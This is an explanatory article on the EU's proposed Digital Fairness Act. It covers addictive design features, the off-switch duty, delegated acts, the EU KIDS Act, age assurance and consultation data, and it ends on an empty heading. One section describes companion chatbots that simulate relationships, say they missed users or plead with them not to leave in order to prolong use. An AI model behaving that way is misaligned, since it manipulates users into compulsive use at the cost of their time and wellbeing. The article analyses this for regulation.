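# Addictive design, minors and age checks in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

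## What the Digital Fairness Act is and which laws surround it

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a proposed European Union law on how businesses may treat consumers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the proposal on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100. It covers many practices, from false claims that a product is almost sold out to subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It would also let consumers turn off addictive design, meaning features of a digital product that can encourage excessive or compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks (counts of how many days in a row a person has used an app). It would bar businesses from offering certain features to minors (people under 18).

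A business that must treat minors differently needs some way of knowing who they are. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues that measures for minors alone would create a need for age checks in more places, as Ströbele Romero reported in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (2026). Whether the DFA would have that effect depends on the exact duties it imposes and on two related laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 and the EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026.

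The DFA is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both agree on a text, and either can seek changes. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a commentary published the day after the proposal, neither had taken a position. So the duties and article numbers may change before adoption.

### An old directive and a new chapter

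The EU already has a general ban on unfair business conduct towards consumers in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005, which the DFA would repeal. In its explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission divides the proposal into two components.

The DFA would turn the UCPD from a directive into a regulation. A directive requires each member state to write national law that achieves a common result, whereas a regulation applies directly and in the same words across the Union, so a single text would replace the 27 national versions. The directive's substance would carry over, including its general clause against unfair practices, its provisions on misleading and aggressive conduct, and the blacklist in its Annex I. The existing derogations for financial services, immovable property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions would also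 remain.

The official reason for the switch is harmonisation. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog puts more weight on enforcement, arguing that the Commission wants to pursue some large infringements itself and can enforce only directly applicable rules. The memorandum supports this reading, because in it the Commission calls the regulation a legal precondition for centralised enforcement.

The other component, Chapter III on digital fairness, is new law that would add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. Article 10 would prohibit dark patterns, which are interfaces designed to deceive or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. Other articles cover influencer marketing, personalised advertising and prices, virtual currencies in games, addictive design (Article 17) and digital contracts.

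The Commission would also gain the power to extend the rules on dark patterns and addictive features later by delegated act, a measure that adds to or amends parts of a law under a power granted by that law. At present, only Parliament and the Council can amend the UCPD's blacklist. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the new power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and would extend it to the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over the power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature and an outright ban on a new practice may be one of them.

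Sibony and colleagues also call the Act's title a misnomer, because the regulation would apply to street markets as much as to web shops. They prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation".

Two companion proposals appeared on the same day. A directive would simplify other consumer rules, such as those on what a business must tell consumers before repeat in-app purchases. A revised Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation would give the Commission its own powers to investigate and impose sanctions in large cross-border cases. The Commission expects the reforms to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

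### How the proposal came about

The European Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, so it presses the Commission to do so through non-binding resolutions. On 12 December 2023, it adopted one on the addictive design of online services. According to *Digital Fairness Act*, a page by Parliament's research service, the resolution called on the Commission to propose legislation against addictive design and to close gaps in the rules on dark patterns.

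The Commission was then conducting its Fitness Check of EU consumer law on digital fairness, whose results it published on 3 October 2024. The review examined how three laws had worked between 2017 and 2023: the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 and the 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. The Commission concluded that all three remained relevant and that their reliance on broad principles had served a diverse market well. It also found gaps and legal uncertainty that significantly affected consumers and businesses. Parliament's research service adds weak enforcement, diverging national approaches and a lack of incentives for traders to aim for high standards. These findings help explain why the DFA keeps the old principles and adds detailed duties.

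In a public consultation that ran until 24 October 2025, consumer organisations asked for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for further regulation. On 19 November the Commission presented its 2030 Consumer Agenda, which scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

A week later, on 26 November 2025, Parliament adopted a second resolution, on the protection of minors online, by 483 votes to 92 with 86 abstentions. Paragraph 14 of the European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025) lists the "persuasive technologies" that the DFA should cover: targeted advertising, influencer marketing, addictive design, loot boxes (purchases with random contents), in-app currencies and dark patterns. The Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report* reports that Christel Schaldemose, the Social Democrat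 who steered the resolution through Parliament, wanted it to guide the DFA. For minors, Parliament asked for a ban on the most harmful addictive practices and for other addictive features to be off by default.

The same resolution called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, with access from 13 where parents agree. The Commission chose a minimum age of 15 in the EU KIDS Act.

### What makes a practice unfair

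The DFA would take its basic terms from the UCPD. A trader is anyone acting for purposes of their trade, business, craft or profession. A commercial practice is, roughly, anything a trader does or omits to do in direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It can take place before, during or after a sale. The definition of a commercial practice largely determines the UCPD's scope, as the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on platform regulation, notes in a policy brief on the DFA.

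Such a practice can be unfair in several ways. A practice on the blacklist is always unfair, whatever its effect. A practice that is not on the list may be misleading, if it deceives consumers or withholds information they need, or aggressive, if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. In either case, an authority must also show that the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken. Finally, a general clause covers any practice that falls short of professional diligence, the standard of skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect from an honest trader, and that is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour.

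The DFA would make any breach of the new Chapter III unfair in itself, under Article 5(4)(c). An authority that found a trader in breach of a duty on addictive design, for example, would not also have to prove a lack of professional diligence or an effect on the average consumer.

In EU law, the average consumer is a legal standard, not a statistical average, and means a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Where a practice targets a particular group, such as children, the standard is an average member of that group. The UCPD also protects consumers who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the DFA would change the wording to "disability, age, credulity, or any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues read this as recognising that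 vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from membership of a category. The gravity requirement limits that gain, since ordinary tiredness while using a phone in the evening would hardly meet it.

Some members of Parliament doubt that the distinction between average and vulnerable consumers makes sense online. Two days before the proposal appeared, Schaldemose told the consumer protection committee that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk, and the liberal member Jeannette Baljeu made a similar point. In May 2026, the DSA Observatory had proposed writing this idea into the general clause, so that exploiting the advantage digital businesses hold over their users would itself breach professional diligence. The Commission kept the general clause and focused on the specific duties of Chapter III.

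The third inherited concept, the transactional decision, matters most for addictive design. Its core meaning is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to exercise a contractual right. Addictive features often do not fit this definition well. For example, a person who watches six more videos because each one starts automatically has not bought or signed anything. The law firm William Fry's *World Consumer Rights Day Part 1* explains that consumer law could already apply to some of these features, but only where they influence a transactional decision. Article 3(3) of the DFA would specify that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony and colleagues present this as a clarification that writes an existing interpretation of the UCPD into law.

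This clarification would make it easier to build a case against autoplay under the general rules. The authority would no longer need to trace the extra viewing to a purchase, because the extra viewing would itself count as the decision. It would still have to show that the feature was misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence, so a separate article on addictive design would still serve a purpose.

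### Which law covers which service

The UCPD applies to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, even if the trader is based elsewhere, and the DFA would too. A game studio in California or a clothing shop in Shenzhen would have to comply when it sells to people in Lyon. Coverage depends on the relationship between a business and a consumer, whatever kind of service the business runs.

The DSA applies to a particular kind of service, online intermediaries, which are companies that carry, store or spread material for others. Its main rule on minors, Article 28, covers online platforms that minors can access, except micro and small enterprises. They must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for minors' privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on these measures, which include turning off, by default, features that can contribute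 to excessive use. The guidelines are not binding, which Parliament noted as a weakness in its November resolution.

The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks to minors. The Commission has already used the DSA against addictive design. In early 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its recommender system (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*).

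The DSA and the DFA use almost the same wording on dark patterns, but the DSA's ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the UCPD or EU data protection law covers. Article 10 of the DFA would apply to every trader with an online interface, including retailers that sell only their own goods. Those retailers are not online platforms, so an explicit prohibition would be new for them.

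The EU KIDS Act would cover social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots, some of which lie outside the DSA's platform rules. It is unrelated to the US bill of the same name, which Mullin (2026) criticises in *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online*. News coverage has concentrated on the proposed minimum age of 15 for children to open their own accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that this is a very small part of a draft with more than 40 articles, which also contains design duties and fairly concrete rules on establishing users' ages.

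Those rules depend on a distinction between methods of age assurance, which covers any way of finding out a user's age or age band. *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026) includes even self-declaration, where the user types in a birth date or ticks a box and nobody checks. Age estimation infers a likely age from signals such as a face or a pattern of behaviour. Age verification relies on a reliable source, such as an identity document or a digital credential. A law can therefore require age assurance without requiring anyone to show an identity document.

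The laws would overlap on some services but not on others. On a video-sharing platform, the EU KIDS Act would restrict addictive features for minors, the DFA would let adults turn them off, and the DSA would still apply to the whole platform. A language-learning app that offers only its own lessons hosts nothing for others, so the DSA's platform duties do not apply to it, and it is not on the EU KIDS Act's list. Of the three laws, only the DFA would govern the app's streaks, for both adults and minors. Data protection law can also apply to a feature that misuses personal data, and the EU's AI Act to one that manipulates people into significant harm.

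| Law | Stage | Whom it binds | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed 11 November 2026 | Any trader targeting consumers in the EU, online or offline | Unfair commercial practices, including dark patterns; an off switch for addictive design; limits on certain features for minors. It leaves age assurance to the EU KIDS Act |
| Digital Services Act | Law since 2022 | Online intermediaries; the duties towards minors bind online platforms, except micro and small ones | Minors' privacy, safety and security; systemic risks on the largest platforms; non-binding guidelines that also cover age assurance |
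| EU KIDS Act | Proposed 17 September 2026 | Social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots | Minimum age for accounts on social networks and video-sharing platforms; safe design for minors; when and how providers must check age |

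## Deciding which features are addictive and giving users an off switch

A business that offers a digital service in the EU would first have to work out whether any part of the service counts as addictive design. Article 17 of the DFA defines the term and gives examples of such features. It would require businesses to let users turn these features off, and would allow the Commission to add more features later.

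Addictive design is a new concept in EU legislation. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted in *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) that the term had no legal definition in August 2025. Unlike dark patterns, it did not appear even in the recitals of an EU act, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) traces its first appearance in an act's binding articles to the DFA and the EU KIDS Act. A business applying Article 17 would therefore have no EU case law on the term to guide it.

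### What counts as addictive design

Stanciuc (*Digital Fairness Act*, The Next Web, 2026) describes the covered features as those "designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use". Domínguez de Olazábal (*The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026) uses the fuller wording "compulsive or excessive use".

A definition that depended on intention alone would be hard to enforce, because few companies write down that they want customers to lose control of their time. The words "reasonably foreseen" would also let an authority rely on what a competent business ought to have expected. Many companies test product changes on some of their users before releasing them to everyone. If such a test showed that a feature kept people in the app far longer, the company could hardly argue later that it had not foreseen the effect.

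The feature would only have to encourage such use, so an authority would not need to find users who had become addicted. "Compulsive" use suggests that a person has trouble stopping, while "excessive" use suggests that the amount is too high by some standard, which the word does not specify. For example, three hours of language practice a day would be excessive for most people but sensible for someone moving to Lisbon next month.

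Patrick Grady, head of European tech at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, criticises the definition on this point, calling addictive design a "made-up category" (ITIF, 2026). He argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that the features cause addiction. He adds that a test based on compulsive or excessive use leaves open whether books and television are addictive too.

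The clinical objection is weaker than it looks, because Article 17 concerns the use a feature encourages and doesn't require a diagnosis. Consumer law can treat lost time as a harm without treating it as a symptom, and the Commission's impact assessment counts its value. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) reports that a US jury found two large social media companies negligent for designing addictive platforms and awarded US$6 million in damages. But the jury judged particular products after hearing evidence, while a business under Article 17 would have to judge its own product in advance.

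Grady's comparison with books is harder to answer. A publisher can foresee that a good thriller will keep some readers up until three in the morning. One possible answer is that most of the features named in Article 17 change how a person continues or stops, regardless of how good the content is. A thriller, by contrast, has chapter endings, and the reader has to turn the page. If courts read the definition this way, it would exclude services that people use heavily only because they like them. On a looser reading, almost any successful entertainment product could qualify.

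The named features would reduce this uncertainty, but how much depends on whether they always meet the definition. If autoplay always does, a video service must provide an off switch. If autoplay is only an example of a feature that can encourage excessive use, the service could argue that its own version doesn't, perhaps because it stops after two episodes. A business that wanted to avoid this dispute would provide the switch either way.

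### How the named features work

Autoplay starts the next video, episode or lesson when the current one ends, usually after a countdown of a few seconds. It relies on inertia, since people have to act to stop watching rather than to continue. It also removes the pause in which they might check the time.

Uninterrupted scrolling has a similar effect on a feed. The app loads new posts before the user reaches the last one, so the feed doesn't end. Older websites divided posts into numbered pages, and users had to make a small decision to continue each time they clicked to the next page. In its preliminary finding against TikTok, the Commission wrote that the app's features "fuel the urge to keep scrolling" and shift users' brains into "autopilot mode", according to Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Hit By EU Ultimatum Over Addictive Design Dangers* (2026).

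Streaks put pressure on users to return every day, because the count goes back to zero after a missed day. The longer the streak, the more a user has to lose, so someone with a 300-day streak may open the app at 11.55 pm and do the shortest exercise just to protect the number. Streaks can also help people keep up a habit they chose. When she presented the proposal, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that many adults like streaks for sport and language learning, as Ströbele Romero reported.

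Push notifications appear on a phone while the app is closed and draw the user back to it. Article 17 would cover only some of them, and sources differ on which ones. Ströbele Romero, writing about the published proposal, refers to misleading push notifications. According to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a summary of press reports by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, a leaked draft covered notifications unrelated to the user's own activity.

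The two tests can give different results. "Your friend replied to your message" would need a switch under neither test if it is true. "Here is what people are watching tonight" may be accurate, but it is unrelated to anything the user did, so it would need a switch only under the draft's test. A test based on misleading content would also add little protection, since the general rules already prohibit misleading practices and the new blacklist would ban fake notifications. The draft's test makes more sense for an article that lets users turn lawful features off.

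All of these features keep users on a service longer, which can earn a business money even when users buy nothing. A social network funded by advertising, for example, can show more advertisements to a person who stays longer. Albert, Sax and Helberger of the DSA Observatory argue that manipulative and addictive patterns follow predictably from business models of this kind. If they are right, competition alone is unlikely to remove the features, because a company that dropped them would lose revenue to rivals that kept them.

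### Chatbots that simulate a relationship

Article 17 would also cover certain interactions with AI. According to Eastmoney, the leaked draft covered systems that simulate an interpersonal relationship to encourage the user to keep interacting, and it would give users a right to turn the function off. *Digital Fairness Act: divieti per social media e chatbot AI* (Colantuoni, 2026), also based on reports of the draft, singles out chatbots that simulate personal relationships. Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that AI interactions remained in the published Article 17.

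Under the draft's wording, a friendly tone would not be enough. A bank's chatbot that says "good morning" and explains a mortgage does not simulate a relationship, and the bank would probably prefer a short conversation. A companion app more clearly simulates a relationship. Its chatbot has a name and a personality, remembers what the user told it last week, and may write that it missed the user or ask them not to leave yet. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that AI companions appeal to people because they are always available and never too busy to talk. A user who feels that someone is waiting has a reason to return even without needing information.

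General chatbots fall somewhere between these cases. Remembering earlier conversations makes a chatbot more useful at work, but also makes it seem more like an acquaintance. A provider would have to decide which behaviours serve the user's task and which mainly prolong the exchange, though a single sentence can do both.

The switch is also harder to design for a companion app than for a video player. Turning off autoplay leaves the video intact, but the simulated relationship is most of what a companion app's customer came for. Removing it altogether would leave a general chatbot. A narrower switch might keep the character and remove pleas to stay, unprompted messages and expressions of hurt when the user leaves. The draft's emphasis on prolonging interaction fits the narrower version better, though a user who wants the whole simulation gone could fairly say that the relationship itself prolongs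 use.

### The line in the EU KIDS Act

The EU KIDS Act, which would ban addictive features for children on the services it covers, uses a different test for chatbots. Roeingh reports that providers of AI companions that minors can access would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to "general conversational chatbots".

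Both proposals address simulated relationships, but the DFA is concerned with compulsive or excessive use and the EU KIDS Act rule with emotional dependency. A provider could therefore comply with one test and fail the other. A fifteen-year-old who talks to a companion for ten minutes each evening, and confides in nobody else, may be dependent on it without using it excessively, and an adult who spends four hours a day in role-play with a chatbot may feel no attachment to it.

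The evidence would differ too. A company can see from its own records how long and how frequent conversations are. Dependency is harder to observe, and Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A provider of a general chatbot for all ages would have to do both assessments, then avoid the offending behaviour with minors and let adults turn off whatever falls under Article 17.

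### Who must offer the switch and what it must do

Because the DFA covers any trader that targets consumers in the EU, Article 17 would apply to businesses that have mostly stayed outside the debate on social media. A streaming service that shows only licensed films would need an off switch for autoplay, and a fashion retailer might need one for a product page that scrolls endlessly.

According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum, the new rules apply only to commercial practices between businesses and consumers. A programmer who publishes a free app as a hobby is not a trader, so the duty would not apply. It also would not apply to a streak on a training platform that a company buys for its staff, because the company is not a consumer.

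The trader's core duty is to let the user turn the feature off. The Commission decided against having such features off by default, so adults would have them until they turned them off. Virkkunen said that the option must be "very visible", according to Ströbele Romero. A commissioner's remark at a presentation is not binding, but it gives a fair idea of what the Commission would expect.

Prominent controls can annoy users. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the DFA for the Greens in Parliament, fears a new "stupid cookie banner" that makes users accept or refuse a series of features whenever they open a site or app. A trader could avoid this by placing a permanent control next to the feature. A button in the corner of a video player, for example, is easy to see and does not interrupt the video.

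Traders would also have to decide how many switches to offer. With a single switch, a user who likes her streak but hates autoplay would have to turn off both. Separate switches would preserve the choice that Virkkunen described, but a long list of them is tiresome to go through. Adding a master switch to the individual ones would take little extra work and avoid both problems.

### Adding features by delegated act

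Because app designers will keep inventing features after the law is in force, Article 17 would let the Commission add features by delegated act. This power is separate from the one in Article 10(3), which would let the Commission add or change blacklisted dark patterns.

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union reserves a law's essential elements to the legislature. In a 2012 judgment on the surveillance of sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice held that rules requiring political choices count as essential. Article 290 also requires a law that delegates power to the Commission to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The law may let Parliament or the Council revoke the power or block a particular act adopted under it.

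The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over Article 10(3), under which a delegated act would ban a practice in all circumstances. The power in Article 17 looks easier to defend. If the Commission added, say, a feature that hides a phone's clock during a game, traders could still offer it as long as they let users turn it off. Parliament and the Council would already have made the main political choice, that addictive features stay lawful for adults but need an off switch.

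But that defence depends on a definition precise enough that the Commission merely applies it to new cases. If almost any engaging product could fit the definition, as ITIF argues, the Commission would in effect decide what counts as addictive, and a company challenging a delegated act would have a better argument. Lawmakers who want the power to survive in court therefore have a reason to tighten the definition.

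Sibony and colleagues would move the Commission's power from Articles 10 and 17 to Article 5, which contains the general prohibition of unfair practices, so that it covers the whole blacklist. This could make the rules on addictive design stricter, because a feature added to the blacklist would be illegal, while one added under Article 17 would only need an off switch.

### Could a feature with a switch still be unlawful?

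Domínguez de Olazábal doubts that a trader can make a feature legally safe just by adding an off switch. She asks whether Article 5's general ban on unfair practices and Article 10's ban on manipulative interfaces could already make some addictive features unlawful even where users can turn them off. She wants lawmakers to clarify this so that a switch never becomes "a convenient defense for manipulation".

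The wording of Article 10(1) gives some support to her question, because it covers interfaces likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers" as well as those likely to deceive or manipulate. Continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, so a feed that keeps people scrolling for an extra hour comes close to this description. Under Article 5(4)(c), a practice that breaches the digital fairness chapter is unfair, but one that complies with the chapter could still be unfair.

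A trader would reply that the specific rule should prevail over the general one. The Commission considered autoplay, streaks and similar features, and proposed an off switch. If an authority could still prohibit ordinary autoplay under Article 10, Article 17 would have little purpose.

The UCPD's definition of material distortion suggests a way between these positions. A practice distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A visible switch that works weakens the argument that a feature does this, because the user knows about the feature and can stop it. But an app that warns users they will lose lessons they have paid for, when they would lose only their streak count, is still misleading them even if they can turn the streak off. Including a feature with a proper switch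 would then usually be lawful, but the feature's wording, timing and targeting could still be unfair.

Compulsive use is the difficult case for this reading, because a person who cannot stop scrolling may be fully informed about the switch and still not use it. If Parliament and the Council do not decide whether that person's ability to decide is legally impaired, the courts would have to.

### Hidden and nagging switches

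A trader could also offer a switch but discourage people from using it. Article 29 addresses this, and Sibony and colleagues summarise it as an outright ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. Article 17 is in that chapter, so the ban would cover how the switch is designed as well as whether the trader offers one.

A video app might put its autoplay control on the sixth screen of a menu called "Playback quality". Because the control exists and works, the company could claim to comply with Article 17. Under Article 29, an authority could answer that the control's location defeats the purpose of the duty. It could make the same objection to a switch that resets with every update, or to an app that removes its streak counter and brings back an identical one called "daily flame".

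The blacklist of ten dark patterns would also specifically prohibit nagging, or repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An app that asked every evening whether the user wanted autoplay back would therefore probably breach it. The blacklist would also prohibit deliberately complicated ways of refusing. According to Eastmoney's summary, the leaked draft also listed confusing double negatives and presenting refusal as the wrong choice. Article 29 would matter most for tricks the blacklist doesn't cover.

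### A language-learning app

An imaginary company sells a language course by subscription and offers a free version with advertisements. Its app counts streaks, sends reminders and starts the next lesson automatically. The company is a trader, and its customers in the EU are consumers. The DFA would apply twelve months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for a law that requires interface changes across the consumer internet.

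The streak and the automatic lessons are named features, so the company would need to let users switch each one off. It could leave both on for adults and explain why it thinks they help people learn.

Not every reminder needs an off switch. The company can leave alone a reminder the user set herself, such as a message at 7 pm. "Thousands of people are practising right now" is unrelated to anything she did and would need a switch under the draft's test. "Your streak ends in two hours" is harder to classify because it concerns her own activity. But it is also part of how the streak works, and turning off the streak would achieve very little if the warnings continued, so the switch for the streak should turn them off too.

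The company would also have to look at features that Article 17 does not name. Like a streak, a weekly league table that drops inactive learners to a lower division penalises absence, and the company could reasonably foresee that some people will practise late at night to avoid being moved down. An AI waiter with whom users practise ordering coffee is an exercise, but if it starts writing that it was sad not to see them yesterday, it begins to resemble the simulated relationships that the article covers.

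The table compares two versions of the app's controls. An authority could probably challenge the designs in the right-hand column under Article 17, Article 29 or the blacklist.

| | Likely to comply | Unlikely to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A labelled control beside the streak and in the lesson player, repeated on the first page of the settings | One control, several menus deep, under "Advanced learning preferences" |
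| Wording | "Streak: on / off" | "Do not disable my motivation tools: yes / no" |
| Effort | One tap, effective at once | A questionnaire, then a 24-hour wait |
| Effect on the streak | The counter and its warnings disappear | The counter disappears, but the warnings continue |
| Effect on lessons | The app stops after each lesson and waits for the user | The next lesson still starts, after a longer countdown |
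| Afterwards | The setting stays as the user left it | The app asks every day whether to turn the streak back on |
| Price | Free for all users | Available only to subscribers |

The table does not settle whether turning off a streak should permanently erase its record. If it does, many users with a 400-day streak will leave the feature on to avoid losing it, so the same fear of loss that keeps people maintaining a streak will also discourage them from using the off switch. Keeping the record in the background, so that users who change their minds can restore it, would be safer.

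## Should addictive features be off by default?

Before settling on Article 17's off switch, the Commission considered making attention-maximising features off by default for everyone and letting users turn on the ones they wanted. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this option in its impact assessment, the study in which it compares possible measures before proposing a law, partly because it was concerned about disrupting business models and consumers' experience.

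Both rules would let adults turn autoplay on or off. They differ for people who never open the settings, who would keep autoplay under the Commission's rule and go without it under an off-by-default rule. The concern about business models assumes that many people would leave features like autoplay off, since companies would lose little if everyone turned them back on. Some of those people would not want autoplay, and others would never get round to turning it on. The case for each default depends largely on the relative size of these two groups.

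### The estimate of €13.7 billion a year

The Commission expects consumers to save €13.7 billion a year. This is the impact assessment's estimate of what they would otherwise lose through unfair practices. Domínguez de Olazábal notes that it includes the value of lost time.

In its 2025 call for evidence, the European Commission cited the Fitness Check's estimate that online problems cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The Commission warned that this was probably too low because it left out lost time and non-financial harm, such as harm to mental health. The new figure for harm prevented is larger than this earlier figure for all the harm counted, which makes sense only if the Commission now counts more kinds of loss or believes the old ones have grown.

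An estimate that puts a price on time is sensitive to its assumptions. If 300 million people each got back one unwanted hour a year, the benefit would be €3 billion at €10 an hour, but only €1.5 billion at €5. The result also depends on which hours count as lost. Someone who watches three episodes in a row has lost time if they meant to go to bed after the first, but not if they had looked forward to all three that week.

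The €13.7 billion covers all the proposed measures, including those on subscriptions and dark patterns, so it can't show whether opt-in or opt-out would be better for autoplay. It may also somewhat overstate the harm the published proposal would prevent, if the Commission calculated it for the assessment's preferred option. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that this option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, which Article 12 of the proposal omits.

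An opinion piece in Euronews (2025) argued that the Commission had not weighed the €7.9 billion against the value of the practices it wanted to regulate. Its main example was personalised advertising, which it said brought EU businesses at least €100 billion in additional sales. Additional sales are not the same as a benefit to consumers, and the example has little to do with autoplay or streaks. But the general point is fair, because turning a feature off by default saves some people time and takes a convenience away from others.

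### Who answered the consultation

The European Commission asked the public about addictive design between July and October 2025. According to its summary of the replies, *Public consultation on the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), 70% of respondents (1,213 of 1,733) wanted new binding rules on the subject. Respondents could choose several answers, and 26% wanted better enforcement of existing rules, while 7% thought no action was necessary.

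The 1,509 respondents who wanted some form of EU action then saw a list of measures. Of these respondents, 78% supported switching addictive features off by default for minors, and 58% supported doing so for all consumers, who could then opt in. Support was 53% for giving consumers more control over the features and 31% for prohibiting some of them for minors.

Domínguez de Olazábal cites the 58% support for opt-in to argue against the Commission's choice. But respondents could tick as many measures as they liked, so they did not have to choose between opt-in and opt-out. "More control", the measure closest to an off switch, received only 83 fewer ticks than opt-in. About 51% of all 1,733 respondents ticked opt-in.

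Consumers made up 74% of respondents, so their answers largely determined the totals. Of those who gave a country, 38% lived in the Netherlands, which has about 4% of the EU's population. At most 20 of the 1,285 consumers who gave their age were minors, so the strong support for protecting minors came almost entirely from adults.

Businesses answered very differently. Only 41 of the 85 large companies and 57 of the 144 business associations wanted enough EU action on addictive design to be asked about specific measures, and few of those supported the measures listed.

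| Group | Number shown the list of measures | Support for the individual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 1,233 | 53–86%, but 31% for prohibiting features for minors |
| Consumer associations | 14 | 57–64% |
| Consumer protection authorities | 11 | 45–64% |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 38 | 21–47% |
| Large companies | 41 | 15–32% |
| Business associations | 57 | 12–18% |

These totals exclude 1,594 replies from consumers, which the Commission attributed to a single campaign and analysed separately. All of them supported binding rules and switching addictive features off by default. Including them would raise support for switching the features off by default from 58% to about 80%.

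Video game players were especially active in the consultation. Tamim (2025), in *Digital Fairness Act Public Consultation*, reports that Stop Destroying Videogames, a campaign against publishers that make purchased games unplayable, directed its supporters to it. He also reports that EU Tech Loop, an outlet that analysed the questionnaire, complained that the questions offered detailed options to supporters of new rules but little room for sceptics to explain their objections.

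The Commission warns that the replies do not represent the views of the EU population. People who fill in a long questionnaire about consumer law usually care about the subject already. The replies are better evidence that consumers and business associations disagree, because the gap between them is too wide to be an accident of who answered. Finding out which default Europeans prefer would require asking randomly chosen adults to choose between the two.

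### Arguments for each default

According to Ströbele Romero, Virkkunen accepts that addictive design can harm adults too, but she wants to leave the choice to them because many like the features.

An opt-in would also leave them that choice, since anyone who likes streaks could turn them on. Her argument is stronger for people who do not yet know what they like. A beginner in Portuguese might find after a month that a streak counter keeps her practising, but if it is off by default, she may never try it.

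Katarina Barley, a Social Democrat in the European Parliament, wants the features off by default because she thinks it is wrong to shift responsibility onto users. Van Sparrentak adds that technology companies had asked for exactly this opt-out approach, in which users have to turn the features off themselves, and she warns of a "historic mistake". The companies' preference suggests that they expect most people to leave the features on, though it doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one.

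Van Sparrentak had raised a more basic objection in January 2026. According to the Digital Fairness Act newsletter's *EU Parliament Debates Digital Fairness Act Consultation*, she asked whether the law can treat a practice as unfair to minors but allow it for adults. It can, because the UCPD's blacklist already prohibits advertisements that directly urge children to buy something, but not those that urge adults to. Her objection is stronger as a matter of policy. If autoplay works by removing the moment at which people decide to stop, it affects adults too, though they may resist it better.

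EDRi's position paper (2026) asks for a stricter rule, under which features that reward users for spending time or money are off by default and users must explicitly choose to turn them on. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that people's enjoyment of a service is weak evidence that they want companies to keep testing how to hold them online longer than they intended. She also asks why the Commission would ban ten dark patterns outright but hesitates over addictive features that also manipulate people.

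One answer is that the two groups of practices differ in what they offer users. No user benefits from a fake notification, whereas autoplay is convenient for someone watching a series while cooking dinner. That convenience justifies allowing autoplay, but not turning it on by default.

In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist for lawmakers published before the proposal, BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, calls in broad terms for them to stop the use of misleading and addictive design. Taken literally, this goes further than either default, because an opt-in would still let companies offer the features to adults.

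Some academics doubt that settings can solve the problem. The DSA Observatory argues that addictive design reflects a structural imbalance of power, which rules aimed at individual decisions cannot adequately address. Mark Leiser, a legal scholar, warned the Commission that if it only listed prohibited dark patterns, platforms would "comply at the surface and compete below it", for example through their ranking algorithms. Platforms could do the same under Article 17, whether addictive features are on or off by default. For example, a video app that stops after each clip can still suggest the next one based on how likely it is to keep the viewer watching.

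### The claim that existing law is enough

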